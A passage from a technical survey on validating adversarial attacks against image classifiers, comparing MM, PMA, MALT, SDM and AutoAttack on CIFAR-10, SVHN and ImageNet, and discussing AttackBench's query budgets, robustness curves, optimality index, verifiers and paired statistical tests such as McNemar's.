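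Ranking classes on images that PGD has already altered works better than ranking them on clean images. With fixed steps on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 48.23% with three targets ranked on clean images and 47.81% with all nine targets. Ranking on PGD-altered images lowered the three-target figure to 47.92%, which removed about three quarters of the difference. But the extra PGD run takes as many steps as another target would, so they kept the clean ranking.

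Early stopping saves time on the images that are easy to fool. Five full runs on every image would take about five times as long as one run of 20-step PGD, or 300 seconds in the CIFAR-10 test below. With early stopping, the attack took 182 seconds.

The gradient search uses Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size, but without its momentum. The rule's benefit depends on the data. With three targets and 20 steps, replacing a fixed step of 2/255 with this rule lowered robust accuracy from 46.92% to 46.69% on CIFAR-10, and from 50.79% to 49.15% on SVHN.

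The attack comes in three versions, which differ only in how long they search:

| Version | Targets | Steps per target | Maximum steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM3 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| MM5 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| MM+ | 9 | 100 | 900 |

MM+ uses as many targets and steps as AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD. It is best seen as that attack with a different loss and no momentum, run without the rest of AutoAttack.

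### The CIFAR-10 result

The main test used a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, which Gao and colleagues had trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The perturbation limit was the usual 8/255. AA again stands for the untargeted ensemble and T-AA for the targeted one that RobustBench uses:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 |
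| CW (fixed size), 20 steps | 49.95% | 62 |
| AA | 46.43% | 3,885 |
| T-AA | 46.12% | 5,970 |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 126 |
| MM5 | 46.34% | 182 |
| MM+ | 46.11% | 1,421 |

MM5 fooled nine more images than AA (a gap of −0.09 points) and 22 fewer than T-AA (+0.22 points). Whether it counts as stronger than AutoAttack therefore depends on which version a paper means. It is slightly weaker than T-AA, the version the leaderboard uses.

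The speed-up also depends on the version. MM5 was about 33 times faster than T-AA, close to the figure of about 32 that Li and colleagues give, but only 21 times faster than AA. The claim that MM5 is both 32 times faster and stronger than AutoAttack therefore combines T-AA's time with AA's accuracy. The abstract of the MM paper gives a third figure, 3% of AutoAttack's time, which compares MM3 with AA. MM3 was 0.26 points weaker than AA on this model.

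The PGD and CW rows make the improvement over older attacks look too large. The paper gives their step size as a quarter of epsilon, or 2/255, but both figures match results it reports elsewhere for a step size of 0.003, less than half that. With steps of 2/255, PGD reached 49.36% and CW 48.48%. MM5 still beats both, but its lead over CW shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.1.

### Where MM5 is weaker

Gao and colleagues repeated the test on a larger network, WRN-34, and on two other datasets. As before, a positive gap means that the MM attack was weaker:

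| Model | MM5 against AA | MM5 against T-AA | MM+ against T-AA | Speed-up of MM5 over T-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.09 | +0.22 | −0.01 | 33 |
| WRN-34, CIFAR-10 | −0.22 | +0.17 | 0.00 | 30 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | −0.35 | +0.19 | 0.00 | 22 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | +0.25 | +1.33 | −0.07 | 43 |

On SVHN, robust accuracy was 48.69% under MM5, 48.44% under AA and 47.36% under T-AA, so MM5 was a weaker attack than both ensembles. MM+ was slightly stronger than T-AA on the same model, so the loss function does not explain MM5's weakness. The cause must be one of MM5's two shortcuts, its five targets or its 20 steps.

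The number of steps is the more likely cause. On SVHN, attacking five targets kept 99.67% of the successes from attacking all nine. About half the images can be fooled, so the lost successes account for less than 0.2 points of robust accuracy, while MM5 trails MM+ by 1.4 points. The fixed-step runs also support this explanation. With nine targets and a step size of 2/255, going from 10 steps to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 1.46 points on SVHN, compared with 0.85 on CIFAR-10. The paper does not report a run with five targets and 100 steps, which would have settled the question. If MM5 is too weak on a new dataset, adding steps is probably a better first change than adding targets.

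A more serious limit is that every version of MM follows gradients and includes no gradient-free attack like Square Attack. Even MM+ would probably miss many of the errors that Square found on the k-winners-take-all network described earlier. The table does not show this limit because all four models had the same kind of adversarial training. The paper also plots results for 18 RobustBench models, but that leaderboard excludes the defences most likely to mask gradients.

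### Later attacks with the same aim

Several newer attacks also try to match AutoAttack with less computation. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; presented at CVPR 2025) introduced the probability margin attack (PMA). *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proposed a better way to choose targets. SDM, the 2026 attack from Liu and colleagues, changes the loss several times during the search. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) lets the search temporarily leave the permitted range, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines attacks that look for the smallest change.

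PMA, MALT and SDM were published without a comparison with MM, so AutoAttack is the only common reference. In the table, the MM rows use T-AA, and PMA+ is PMA followed by targeted Auto-PGD:

| Attack | Maximum gradient steps per image | Models | Gap to AutoAttack, in points | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM5 | 100 | 4 | +0.17 to +1.33 | 22 to 43 |
| PMA | 100 | 29 | −0.03 to +0.37 | 31, timed on one model |
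| SDM, short run | 100 | 1 | +0.21 | 36 |
| SDM, long run | 500 | 8 | −0.22 to +0.67 | 5 to 7 |
| MM+ | 900 | 4 | −0.07 to 0 | 4 to 6 |
| MALT | 900 | 9 | −0.07 to 0 | 3 to 5 |
| PMA+ | 1,000 | 29 | −0.15 to −0.02 | 4 |

MM+, MALT and PMA+ were at least as strong as AutoAttack on every model tested and roughly four or five times faster. All three run a targeted gradient attack for 100 steps on each of nine classes, much as AutoAttack does, but save time by leaving out FAB and Square. The attacks that were more than 20 times faster than AutoAttack took at most 100 steps per image and were slightly weaker on most models. A claim to match AutoAttack everywhere in a thirtieth of the time would go well beyond any of these results.

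#### PMA

PMA replaces the logits in the untargeted margin loss with probabilities. If m is the leading wrong class, the loss is p_m − p_y, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x (p_m - p_y) = p_y \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_m \nabla_x \log p_m.$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the true class's score and raises the scores of all the wrong classes. The second pushes towards the leading wrong class and gains weight as that class becomes more likely. In the horse example, dog would get some of the push from the first term even while deer is ahead. PMA uses only one of the two probabilities for its first 25 steps and the full loss for the other 75.

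Xie and colleagues compared this loss with cross-entropy, DLR and the plain margin on 29 leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It was the strongest on every model, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. By contrast, a probability version of the loss in the MM paper fooled 47 fewer images than the plain logit difference, but that test fixed the target class in advance. Spreading the push over several classes helps an attack with no fixed target, but probably hinders one that has a fixed target.

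The full PMA was weaker than AutoAttack on 26 of the 29 models, and the average gap across all 29 was about 0.1 points. Its largest gaps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.37 and 0.34 points, were both on models that mix the outputs of separate classifiers. On that CIFAR-10 model, pooling PMA with 16 other attacks brought robust accuracy 0.99 points below AutoAttack's figure, so AutoAttack was also weak there. On the other nine CIFAR-10 models, the pooled attacks brought robust accuracy at most 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure.

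Like cross-entropy, PMA's loss has a gradient that rounds to zero when a model is extremely confident. This rarely happens with leaderboard models, so the 29 results do not measure how well PMA works against a defence that inflates the model's logits.

#### MALT

MALT changes only the choice of targets. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's nine targets leave 990 wrong classes untried. MALT considers the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and gives each class j a score based on how far behind it is and how quickly an attack can close the distance:

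$$\text{score}_j = \frac{z_j(x) - z_y(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_j(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x)\|}.$$

Here y is the class that the model predicts for the clean image. The scores are negative, and the attack targets the nine classes whose scores are closest to zero. In the horse example, deer is 1 behind and can gain 0.8, while dog is 2 behind and can gain 2.5. If we use those gains as the gradient norms, deer scores −1.25 and dog −0.8, so MALT would try dog first. Melamed and colleagues prove that choosing targets this way is optimal for a linear model under an l2 limit. Their tests use neural networks and l-infinity limits, where the method is only a good guess.

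The guess works well in practice. On one ImageNet image where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. Across four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet models, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did. It also succeeded on a few more, at most seven of 10,000 images on CIFAR-100 and three of 5,000 on ImageNet. Random variation between runs could produce differences of that size, so on CIFAR-100 Melamed and colleagues counted only successes against classes outside the nine that AutoAttack targets.

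On CIFAR-10, MALT with nine targets cannot add any new target classes, because AutoAttack already tries all nine. MALT's ranking might still help an attack such as MM5 that tries only some of them, but neither paper tests that combination.

#### SDM

SDM first lowers the true class's probability. It then lowers the second-highest probability, the third-highest and so on, to concentrate the remaining probability on the leading wrong class. Liu and colleagues mainly compare it with PGD, CW and Auto-PGD, giving each attack 500 steps. On four ResNet-34 models for CIFAR-10, its success rate was on average 4.2 points higher than Auto-PGD's.

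The choice of baseline accounts for much of that lead. The Auto-PGD results were within a point of PGD's on all four models, which suggests that both used cross-entropy. CW, which uses a margin loss, came much closer to SDM, trailing it by an average of 1.8 points. Auto-PGD also had to split its 500 steps into ten runs of 50, although it does better with longer runs.

SDM was stronger than AutoAttack on two of eight CIFAR models and weaker on the other six. Liu and colleagues also ran SDM on five ImageNet models from RobustBench, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the leaderboard's. They had enough compute to run AutoAttack on only one of these, a Swin-L transformer, where AutoAttack took 112 hours and SDM took three. Robust accuracy was 29.48% under AutoAttack and 29.69% under SDM. They list AutoAttack's parts as APGD, FAB and Square but don't say whether any were targeted, so it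 is unclear which version SDM nearly matched.

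## Making the comparison fair: equal cost and more than one perturbation size

The tests of newer attacks described above used different models, budgets and versions of AutoAttack, so their results are hard to compare. A difference in robust accuracy can be attributed to the attacks only if both run on the same model and images, under the same norm and epsilon, and with the same amount of compute. If the new attack's main advantage is speed, the amounts of compute will differ, but researchers still have to measure both in the same unit. The baseline also needs sensible settings and working code, or the new attack will only beat a weakened version of it.

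### Preprocessing and rounding

Many classifiers first standardise each colour value by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an attack that applies its limit of 8/255 after this step can change each original colour value by only 2/255. It would look far weaker than an attack that applies the same limit before standardising.

Rounding can also change the result. Attacks compute with fractional colour values, which ordinary image files round to whole numbers. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports an example with Latent-HSJA, an attack whose images lie on the boundary between two classes. After 360 queries, the attack reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9%. Further queries moved the images closer to the originals, and accuracy rose to 45.2% because many returned to their original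 class when saved as 8-bit files. Rounding is likely to hurt an attack that looks for the smallest change more than one that uses the whole permitted range, so both attacks should be scored at the same stage, either before or after rounding.

### What a badly set baseline costs

Gao and colleagues ran PGD, CW (fixed size) and a nine-target margin attack on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with several step sizes. Epsilon was 8/255 throughout, and the figures are robust accuracies:

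| Step size | Steps per run | PGD | CW (fixed size) | Nine-target margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 20 | 51.14% | 49.95% | 47.81% |
| 0.003 | 40 | 50.16% | 49.13% | 47.01% |
| 1/255 | 20 | 50.28% | 49.19% | 47.06% |
| 1/255 | 40 | 49.30% | 48.45% | 46.38% |
| 2/255 | 10 | 50.54% | 49.38% | 47.28% |
| 2/255 | 20 | 49.36% | 48.48% | 46.43% |
| 4/255 | 10 | 49.52% | 48.60% | 46.55% |

The paper labels the second row 1/255, which would duplicate the fourth, so 0.003 is probably the intended value.

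PGD's figure ranges from 49.30% to 51.14%. A new attack that reached 50% would beat PGD by 1.1 points in the first row and lose to it by 0.7 in the fourth. In every row, CW is stronger than PGD by about a point. But comparing CW in the first row with PGD at a step size of 2/255, both with 20 steps, would make PGD look stronger by 0.6 points. On SVHN, PGD's figures span 2.2 points.

More steps do not guarantee a stronger attack. Ten steps of 4/255 beat 20 steps of 1/255 with half the computation. The smallest step size may also be too small for the permitted range. Twenty steps of 0.003 can move a colour value by at most 0.060, but the range from −8/255 to +8/255 is 0.063 wide, so a value that starts at one end cannot reach the other.

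Tuning the baseline as carefully as the new attack makes the comparison fairer. Croce and Hein did this when they compared Auto-PGD with PGD at its best fixed step size.

### A shared query budget

The number of steps is a poor measure of compute because each attack's steps use different passes through the model. A PGD step takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes a second backward pass. Square Attack uses only forward passes. Counting each pass as one query puts these attacks on a common scale.

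*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, is a benchmark that compared 20 gradient-based attacks with a limit of 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps of PGD. The researchers collected 102 implementations from six public libraries and the attacks' original code, counting an implementation once for each norm it supports. They tested the l2 and l-infinity norms, as well as l0, which counts how many values change, and l1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

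Cinà and colleagues tested attacks against five models on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and four models on 5,000 ImageNet images. Some models were undefended, several used adversarial training, and one was a k-winners-take-all network. To save computation on ImageNet, they ran only 35 of the 102 implementations, leaving out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. They identify each image by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so that anyone adding an attack later can check that they are using the same images.

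A wrapper around the model enforces the budget, so the attack's code doesn't need to change. The wrapper counts the queries for each image. After 2,000 queries, it returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found so far, because some implementations return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

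Attacks with a fixed epsilon, such as PGD, need a search to find the smallest change that fools the model. For l-infinity, the search starts at 1/255, doubles epsilon after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one epsilon that fails and one that works, it tries values in between. The search's ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so PGD gets about 100 steps at each epsilon.

A common budget does not suit every attack equally well. The original Carlini-Wagner attack used up to 200,000 steps per target, but Cinà and colleagues limited its entire search to 2,000 queries, so its low ranking does not show how strong it is when run at full length. Query counts also do not fully measure running time, so a claim about speed needs both. On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, one library's PGD took 282 seconds for nearly 2,000 queries per image, while the original targeted Auto-PGD took 626 seconds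 for about 1,200.

### Robustness curves and the optimality index

AttackBench compares attacks at every epsilon at once. If d_a(x) is the smallest change with which attack a fools the model on image x, robust accuracy at a given epsilon is

$$r_a(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[d_a(x) > \epsilon\big],$$

where n is the number of images and the bracket counts 1 when the image survives. Plotting this against epsilon gives the robustness curve. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as epsilon grows. A stronger attack has a lower curve.

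The attack frontier is the curve that results from taking, for each image, the smallest change found by any attack in the pool. The optimality index measures how close one attack comes to it:

$$\text{index}(a) = \frac{r(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{r(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

Here r(0) is accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the epsilon at which the frontier reaches zero, and A_a and A_* are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier up to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds below ε₀ has area r(0)ε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, or 100%. AttackBench ranks attacks by their average index over all models.

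Three images are enough to see how the index works. Suppose the model classifies all three correctly, and two attacks need changes of these sizes, in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area up to 10 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6.00 | 0.86 |
| Attack B | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5.67 | 0.93 |
| Frontier | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5.33 | 1.00 |

The frontier reaches zero at 10, so the area of the box is 1 × 10 = 10. The area under a curve is the average of the distances, counting any distance above 10 as 10. For attack A this is (2 + 6 + 10)/3 = 6, and the index is (10 − 6)/(10 − 5.33) = 0.86.

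The index ranks B higher, but which attack is stronger at a single epsilon depends on the epsilon. At 2.5, the model's robust accuracy is 67% under A and 100% under B, so A is stronger. At 5, it is still 67% under A but 33% under B, so B is stronger. At 8, it is 33% under both, so a test at that epsilon alone would show no difference between them.

Because of the cut at ε₀, the index doesn't penalize an attack for needing a larger change than the frontier value on the image that sets ε₀. For example, A needs a larger change than B on image 3, but A's index would be the same if it needed exactly 10.

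### Which attacks ranked highest

The table gives the two highest average indices under each norm. DDN, FMN, PDPGD and σ-zero all look for the smallest change that causes an error:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| l1 | PDPGD 93.2%, l1 version of Auto-PGD 90.9% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| l2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% |
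| l-infinity | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

Under l-infinity, targeted Auto-PGD came first on both datasets, even though its search over epsilon left only a fraction of the budget for each value. This supports using it as a reference under that norm, but not under every norm. PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 under l1 but scored only 39.3% under l0.

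None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Some of AttackBench's developers also created σ-zero, DDN and FMN, so it matters that the benchmark's code is public and others can repeat the rankings. MM5 is not among the 20 attacks.

No attack reached 100%, so even the best one needed larger changes than another attack on some images.

### When the same attack gives different results

Implementations of the same attack often performed very differently. On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, the original Auto-PGD implementation scored 97.5%, while the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues trace ART's weak results to its default of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts use up queries at each epsilon, so the attack runs out of queries before it reaches smaller perturbations. With unlimited queries, the same default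 could make the attack stronger.

The paper's main example is a larger drop under l1, from 90.9% to about 26%. That comparison is less controlled, because the higher score comes from the version of Auto-PGD designed for l1 and the lower one from ART's ordinary version.

On ImageNet under l-infinity, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR loss. The loss may not explain the whole difference, since the two implementations performed similarly on CIFAR-10.

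Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, of which they describe three:

- The original code for BB, an attack that searches along the class boundary, crashes unless all its starting images fool the model.
- Torchattacks' version of DeepFool fails on a batch of images if one has a label equal to the number of classes.
- The l0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes when it projects an image back into the permitted range.

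A weak attack that runs normally is a greater danger to validation than one that crashes, because it produces a plausible robust accuracy. One simple test is to remove the limit on epsilon, since a working attack should then fool the model on every image. Even with no limit, Foolbox's version of BB fooled CIFAR-10 models on only about 40% of images, so its results at any fixed epsilon would have been meaningless.

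Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark more briefly in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, which contains no new experiments. They group the causes of unfair comparisons into mismatched models and metrics, unchecked implementations, and unequal computation. They also announce an online leaderboard and connect the problem to the EU AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A certificate of robustness based on a faulty attack would give users false assurance.

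### Why one epsilon is not enough

Every attack leaves the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged at an epsilon of zero, and every working attack reduces it to zero at a very large epsilon. Two attacks can therefore differ only at epsilons between these extremes, and a test near either extreme can miss the difference.

Gao and colleagues' results for the ResNet-18 show the gap opening up:

| Epsilon | PGD | CW (fixed size) | Nine-target margin attack | PGD's gap to the nine-target attack |
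|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.90% | 68.06% | 67.20% | +0.70 |
| 8/255 | 51.14% | 49.95% | 47.81% | +3.33 |
| 12/255 | 45.53% | 43.85% | 40.91% | +4.62 |

At 4/255, PGD looks almost as good as an attack that takes up to nine times as many steps, but at 12/255 it misses errors on almost 5% of the images. PGD is slightly stronger than CW at 4/255 and weaker at the other two sizes. On the larger WRN-34, PGD is still stronger than CW at 8/255 and is weaker only at 12/255.

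These gaps combine several effects. The nine-target attack has a different loss and a larger budget than PGD. PGD's figure at 8/255 also matches the run with a step size of 0.003. If Gao and colleagues kept that step size at 12/255, 20 steps would cover less than two thirds of the permitted range, and part of the larger gap would come from the poorly chosen step size.

Testing at more than one perturbation size matters for threat shifts that change epsilon. An attack validated only at 8/255 could be weaker relative to the reference at 12/255, which would make the model look more robust to larger perturbations than it is.

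### Ensembles compared with AutoAttack

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), whose team includes several of AttackBench's developers, applies the optimality index to ensembles of attacks. Its pool contains seven attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, including a new version of Auto-PGD adapted to do this. Each attack can run with different random starts or target classes, and each run uses at most 1,000 queries.

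The researchers used 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They built their ensembles on 17 of the models and kept 13 for testing. The algorithm starts with no attacks and, at each stage, gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per added query. The researchers saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and each larger ensemble extends the smaller one. The average index on the 13 held-out models stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the other 17, so the choice of attacks was not tailored to those 17.

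With 12,000 queries, the ensembles compare with AutoAttack on the held-out models as follows. A positive advantage means that the ensemble left a lower robust accuracy:

| Norm | Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve | Ensemble at least as good at the standard epsilon | Average advantage at the standard epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | +0.6 points |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | +1.5 points |
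| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The results in the l-infinity row depend on the choice of measure. The ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on most models over the whole curve, but on only five at the epsilon that RobustBench uses, and four of those are ties. Its largest deficit is 0.9 points, on an ImageNet model.

AutoAttack also uses fewer queries at a single epsilon, because it stops working on an image once it has fooled the model. On the held-out models under l-infinity, it averaged between 192 and 6,691 queries per image. These averages are consistent with roughly 9,700 queries for an image that survives and 200 for one that does not, so a more robust model takes more queries to test. The ensemble uses 12,000 queries on every image but produces the whole curve, while AutoAttack needs a new run for each epsilon. On this evidence, AutoAttack remains the better choice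 for a benchmark that reports one l-infinity limit, but there is a strong case for using the ensembles for curves or the l2 norm.

Testing at several perturbation sizes can also change how models rank. When the researchers ran AutoAttack at ten values of epsilon, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under l-infinity.

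#### How the AutoAttack curve was drawn

AutoAttack tests whether it can fool the model at one epsilon, but doesn't find the smallest change that would fool it. To estimate AutoAttack's curve, the researchers ran it at ten values of epsilon for each model. Nine were percentiles of the distances on the attack frontier, and the tenth was the standard epsilon. They joined the results with straight lines and computed the area underneath.

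A straight line can misstate the area. Suppose robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 40% at 6/255 and 20% at 12/255, so the line gives 30% at 9/255. If most of the additional errors appear soon after 6/255, the true figure might be 26%, and the line would make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. If most appear close to 12/255, the line would make it look stronger. The ensemble's curve avoids this error because it uses the exact distance found for every image.

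The error may be small, but so are the differences under l-infinity. Averaged over the held-out models, the index is 99.57% for the ensemble and about 99.23% for AutoAttack. Drawing the ensemble's curve from the same ten values of epsilon would have made the comparison fairer. The l2 result depends less on interpolation, since the ensemble also does better at the standard epsilon, where the researchers measured both attacks directly.

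The choice of pool may also favour the ensembles, because their attacks come from the pool that defines the frontier, while AutoAttack is outside it. If only AutoAttack finds a small perturbation for an image, the frontier does not change, and the ensemble is not penalised for missing that perturbation.

### Can the index show closeness to the true optimum?

An index of 100% means that an attack matches the best result in its pool, but the whole pool may be weak. Suppose we add attack C to the three-image example, and C needs changes of only 2, 3 and 7. The frontier then reaches zero at 7 instead of 10. A's index falls from 0.86 to 0.67 and B's from 0.93 to 0.78, although neither attack has changed.

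Measuring how far an attack's result is from the smallest possible change requires a verifier, a program that can prove no smaller change works. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used one to check the Carlini-Wagner attack on a tiny MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They took ten images and tried all nine wrong classes for each. Under l-infinity, the verifier finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average change was 0.042, compared with an average proven minimum of 0.038. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the verifier finished in 81 cases, and the attack's average was 0.211, compared with a minimum of 0.193.

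Many errors were larger than the averages, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the change the attack had found. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too, and starting from random points did not help much. Adding more attacks to a pool helps little if they all follow the gradient towards the same poor solution.

Pools of different attacks can do better. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared the best result from seven attacks with the exact minimum distance on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 2.04% to 4.65%, and its estimates tracked the exact values almost perfectly. This is the best direct evidence that a pool's frontier can lie near the true one.

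Even an error of that size could matter when validating an attack. At an epsilon of 8/255, it amounts to about 0.16/255 to 0.37/255. Under the nine-target attack, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell by 4.8 points for each 1/255 increase in epsilon between 4/255 and 8/255, and by 1.7 points between 8/255 and 12/255. If the same percentage error applied to that network, the pool would overstate its robust accuracy by roughly 0.3 to 1.8 points. Many newer attacks differ from AutoAttack by less than that. The estimate is rough because the error on large networks could be smaller or much larger.

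Verifiers can also compute exact robust accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives the first exact figures for MNIST classifiers under l-infinity, using a verifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than an earlier one. Researchers can check a new attack against such figures on small models, but no exact figures exist for the large networks on RobustBench.

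The index is least trustworthy on models with masked gradients. AttackBench includes a k-winners-take-all network, but all the attacks in its pool use gradients. One of them could score close to 100% on that network and still miss the many errors that Square Attack finds on models of this type. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that it has the same limitation and notes that gradient-free attacks could join the pool, since the frontier needs only the distance each attack finds for each image.

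## Comparing two attacks on one model, image by image

Pooling two attacks helps only if they fool the model on different images, and their robust accuracies alone don't show whether they do. In Gao and colleagues' test on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the targeted AutoAttack fooled 22 more of the 10,000 images than MM5 did. Both of these invented cases would produce exactly the robust accuracies they measured:

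| | Nested successes | Mixed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks fool the model | 5,366 | 5,266 |
| Only MM5 does | 0 | 100 |
| Only AutoAttack does | 22 | 122 |
| Neither does | 4,612 | 4,512 |
| Robust accuracy, attacks pooled | 46.12% | 45.12% |

In the nested case, MM5 is a slightly weaker substitute for AutoAttack and adds nothing to it. In the mixed case, each attack misses at least 100 errors that the other finds, and AutoAttack's figure is a full point too high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of AI systems, where the same average difference can hide the fact that each system solves tasks the other doesn't, and this can't be recovered from the averages. Researchers validating an attack should therefore save one result per image for each attack.

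### Two attacks with nearly the same successes

Gao and colleagues published such counts when they compared the plain logit difference with six rescaled versions of it. Each attack took 20 fixed steps per target. For the version with targeted DLR, the full table is:

| | DLR succeeds | DLR fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logits succeed | 5,076 | 143 | 5,219 |
| Plain logits fail | 2 | 4,779 | 4,781 |
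| Total | 5,078 | 4,922 | 10,000 |

This is close to the nested case. The plain version fooled the model on all but two of the images where DLR succeeded, and on 143 others.

The 5,219 successes exactly match the 47.81% robust accuracy the paper reports for nine targets, so they include images the model misclassified before any attack. Those images belong in the top-left cell and don't affect the 143 or the 2, but they affect percentages calculated from these counts. If the model got 8,200 images right without an attack, the difference of 141 images would be 1.41% of the whole test set but 1.72% of those 8,200. Two papers that use different denominators would therefore report different success rates for the same attack.

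Two attacks can fool the same number of images without fooling the same ones. In Croce and Hein's test of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy Auto-PGD and targeted FAB fooled the same number of images, and the full AutoAttack fooled 71 more than either. Each could therefore have fooled between 0 and 71 images that the other missed.

Two of Gao and colleagues' rescalings overlap completely. One divides the logit difference by the true class's logit, and the other divides it by the sum of the two logits. Both fooled 5,165 images and had the same overlap with the plain version. Because each loss rises whenever the ratio of the target's logit to the true logit rises, their gradients have the same signs, and PGD takes the same steps with either one.

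### Paired and unpaired error

On these 10,000 images, the difference of 141 is an exact count. Statistical error matters when researchers want to claim that the difference would hold on other images from the same source. The standard error estimates how much a figure would typically vary between random samples. For a single robust accuracy p on n images, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

The error of a difference depends on whether both attacks ran on the same images. If b images fall only to one attack and c only to the other, the two formulas are

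$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With b = 143 and c = 2, the standard error of the 1.41-point difference is 0.71 points unpaired and 0.12 paired. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 0.02 to 2.80 points unpaired and 1.18 to 1.64 paired. An unpaired test would need about 350,000 images to match the paired test's precision.

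The unpaired formula assumes the results come from unrelated sets of images. It therefore includes variance from one attack drawing easier images than the other, which cannot happen when they share a test set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses the correction as a covariance, which measures how far two sets of results rise and fall together. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Here the correlation between the attacks' results is 0.97, so nearly all the variance cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. It also gives a version of the standard error for items in related groups, which would suit a test set with several altered copies of each photograph.

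The table gives standard errors in percentage points for robust accuracy near 50%. The last two columns assume that the attacks disagree as often as the plain and DLR versions did:

| Images | One robust accuracy | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.12 |

Even with the full CIFAR-10 test set, an estimate of robust accuracy has a margin of error of about one percentage point at 95% confidence. Comparing two attacks image by image can still detect much smaller differences between them.

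### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements between two attacks favour one of them by more than chance would explain. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) traces it to Quinn McNemar in 1947 and recommends it over a test that compares two proportions as if they were unrelated. The test ignores every image on which the attacks agree. Its null hypothesis is that each remaining image was equally likely to fall to either attack, like a coin toss. The usual statistic, with a small correction for working with whole numbers, is

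$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. For counts of 143 and 2, the statistic is 140²/145, or about 135, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

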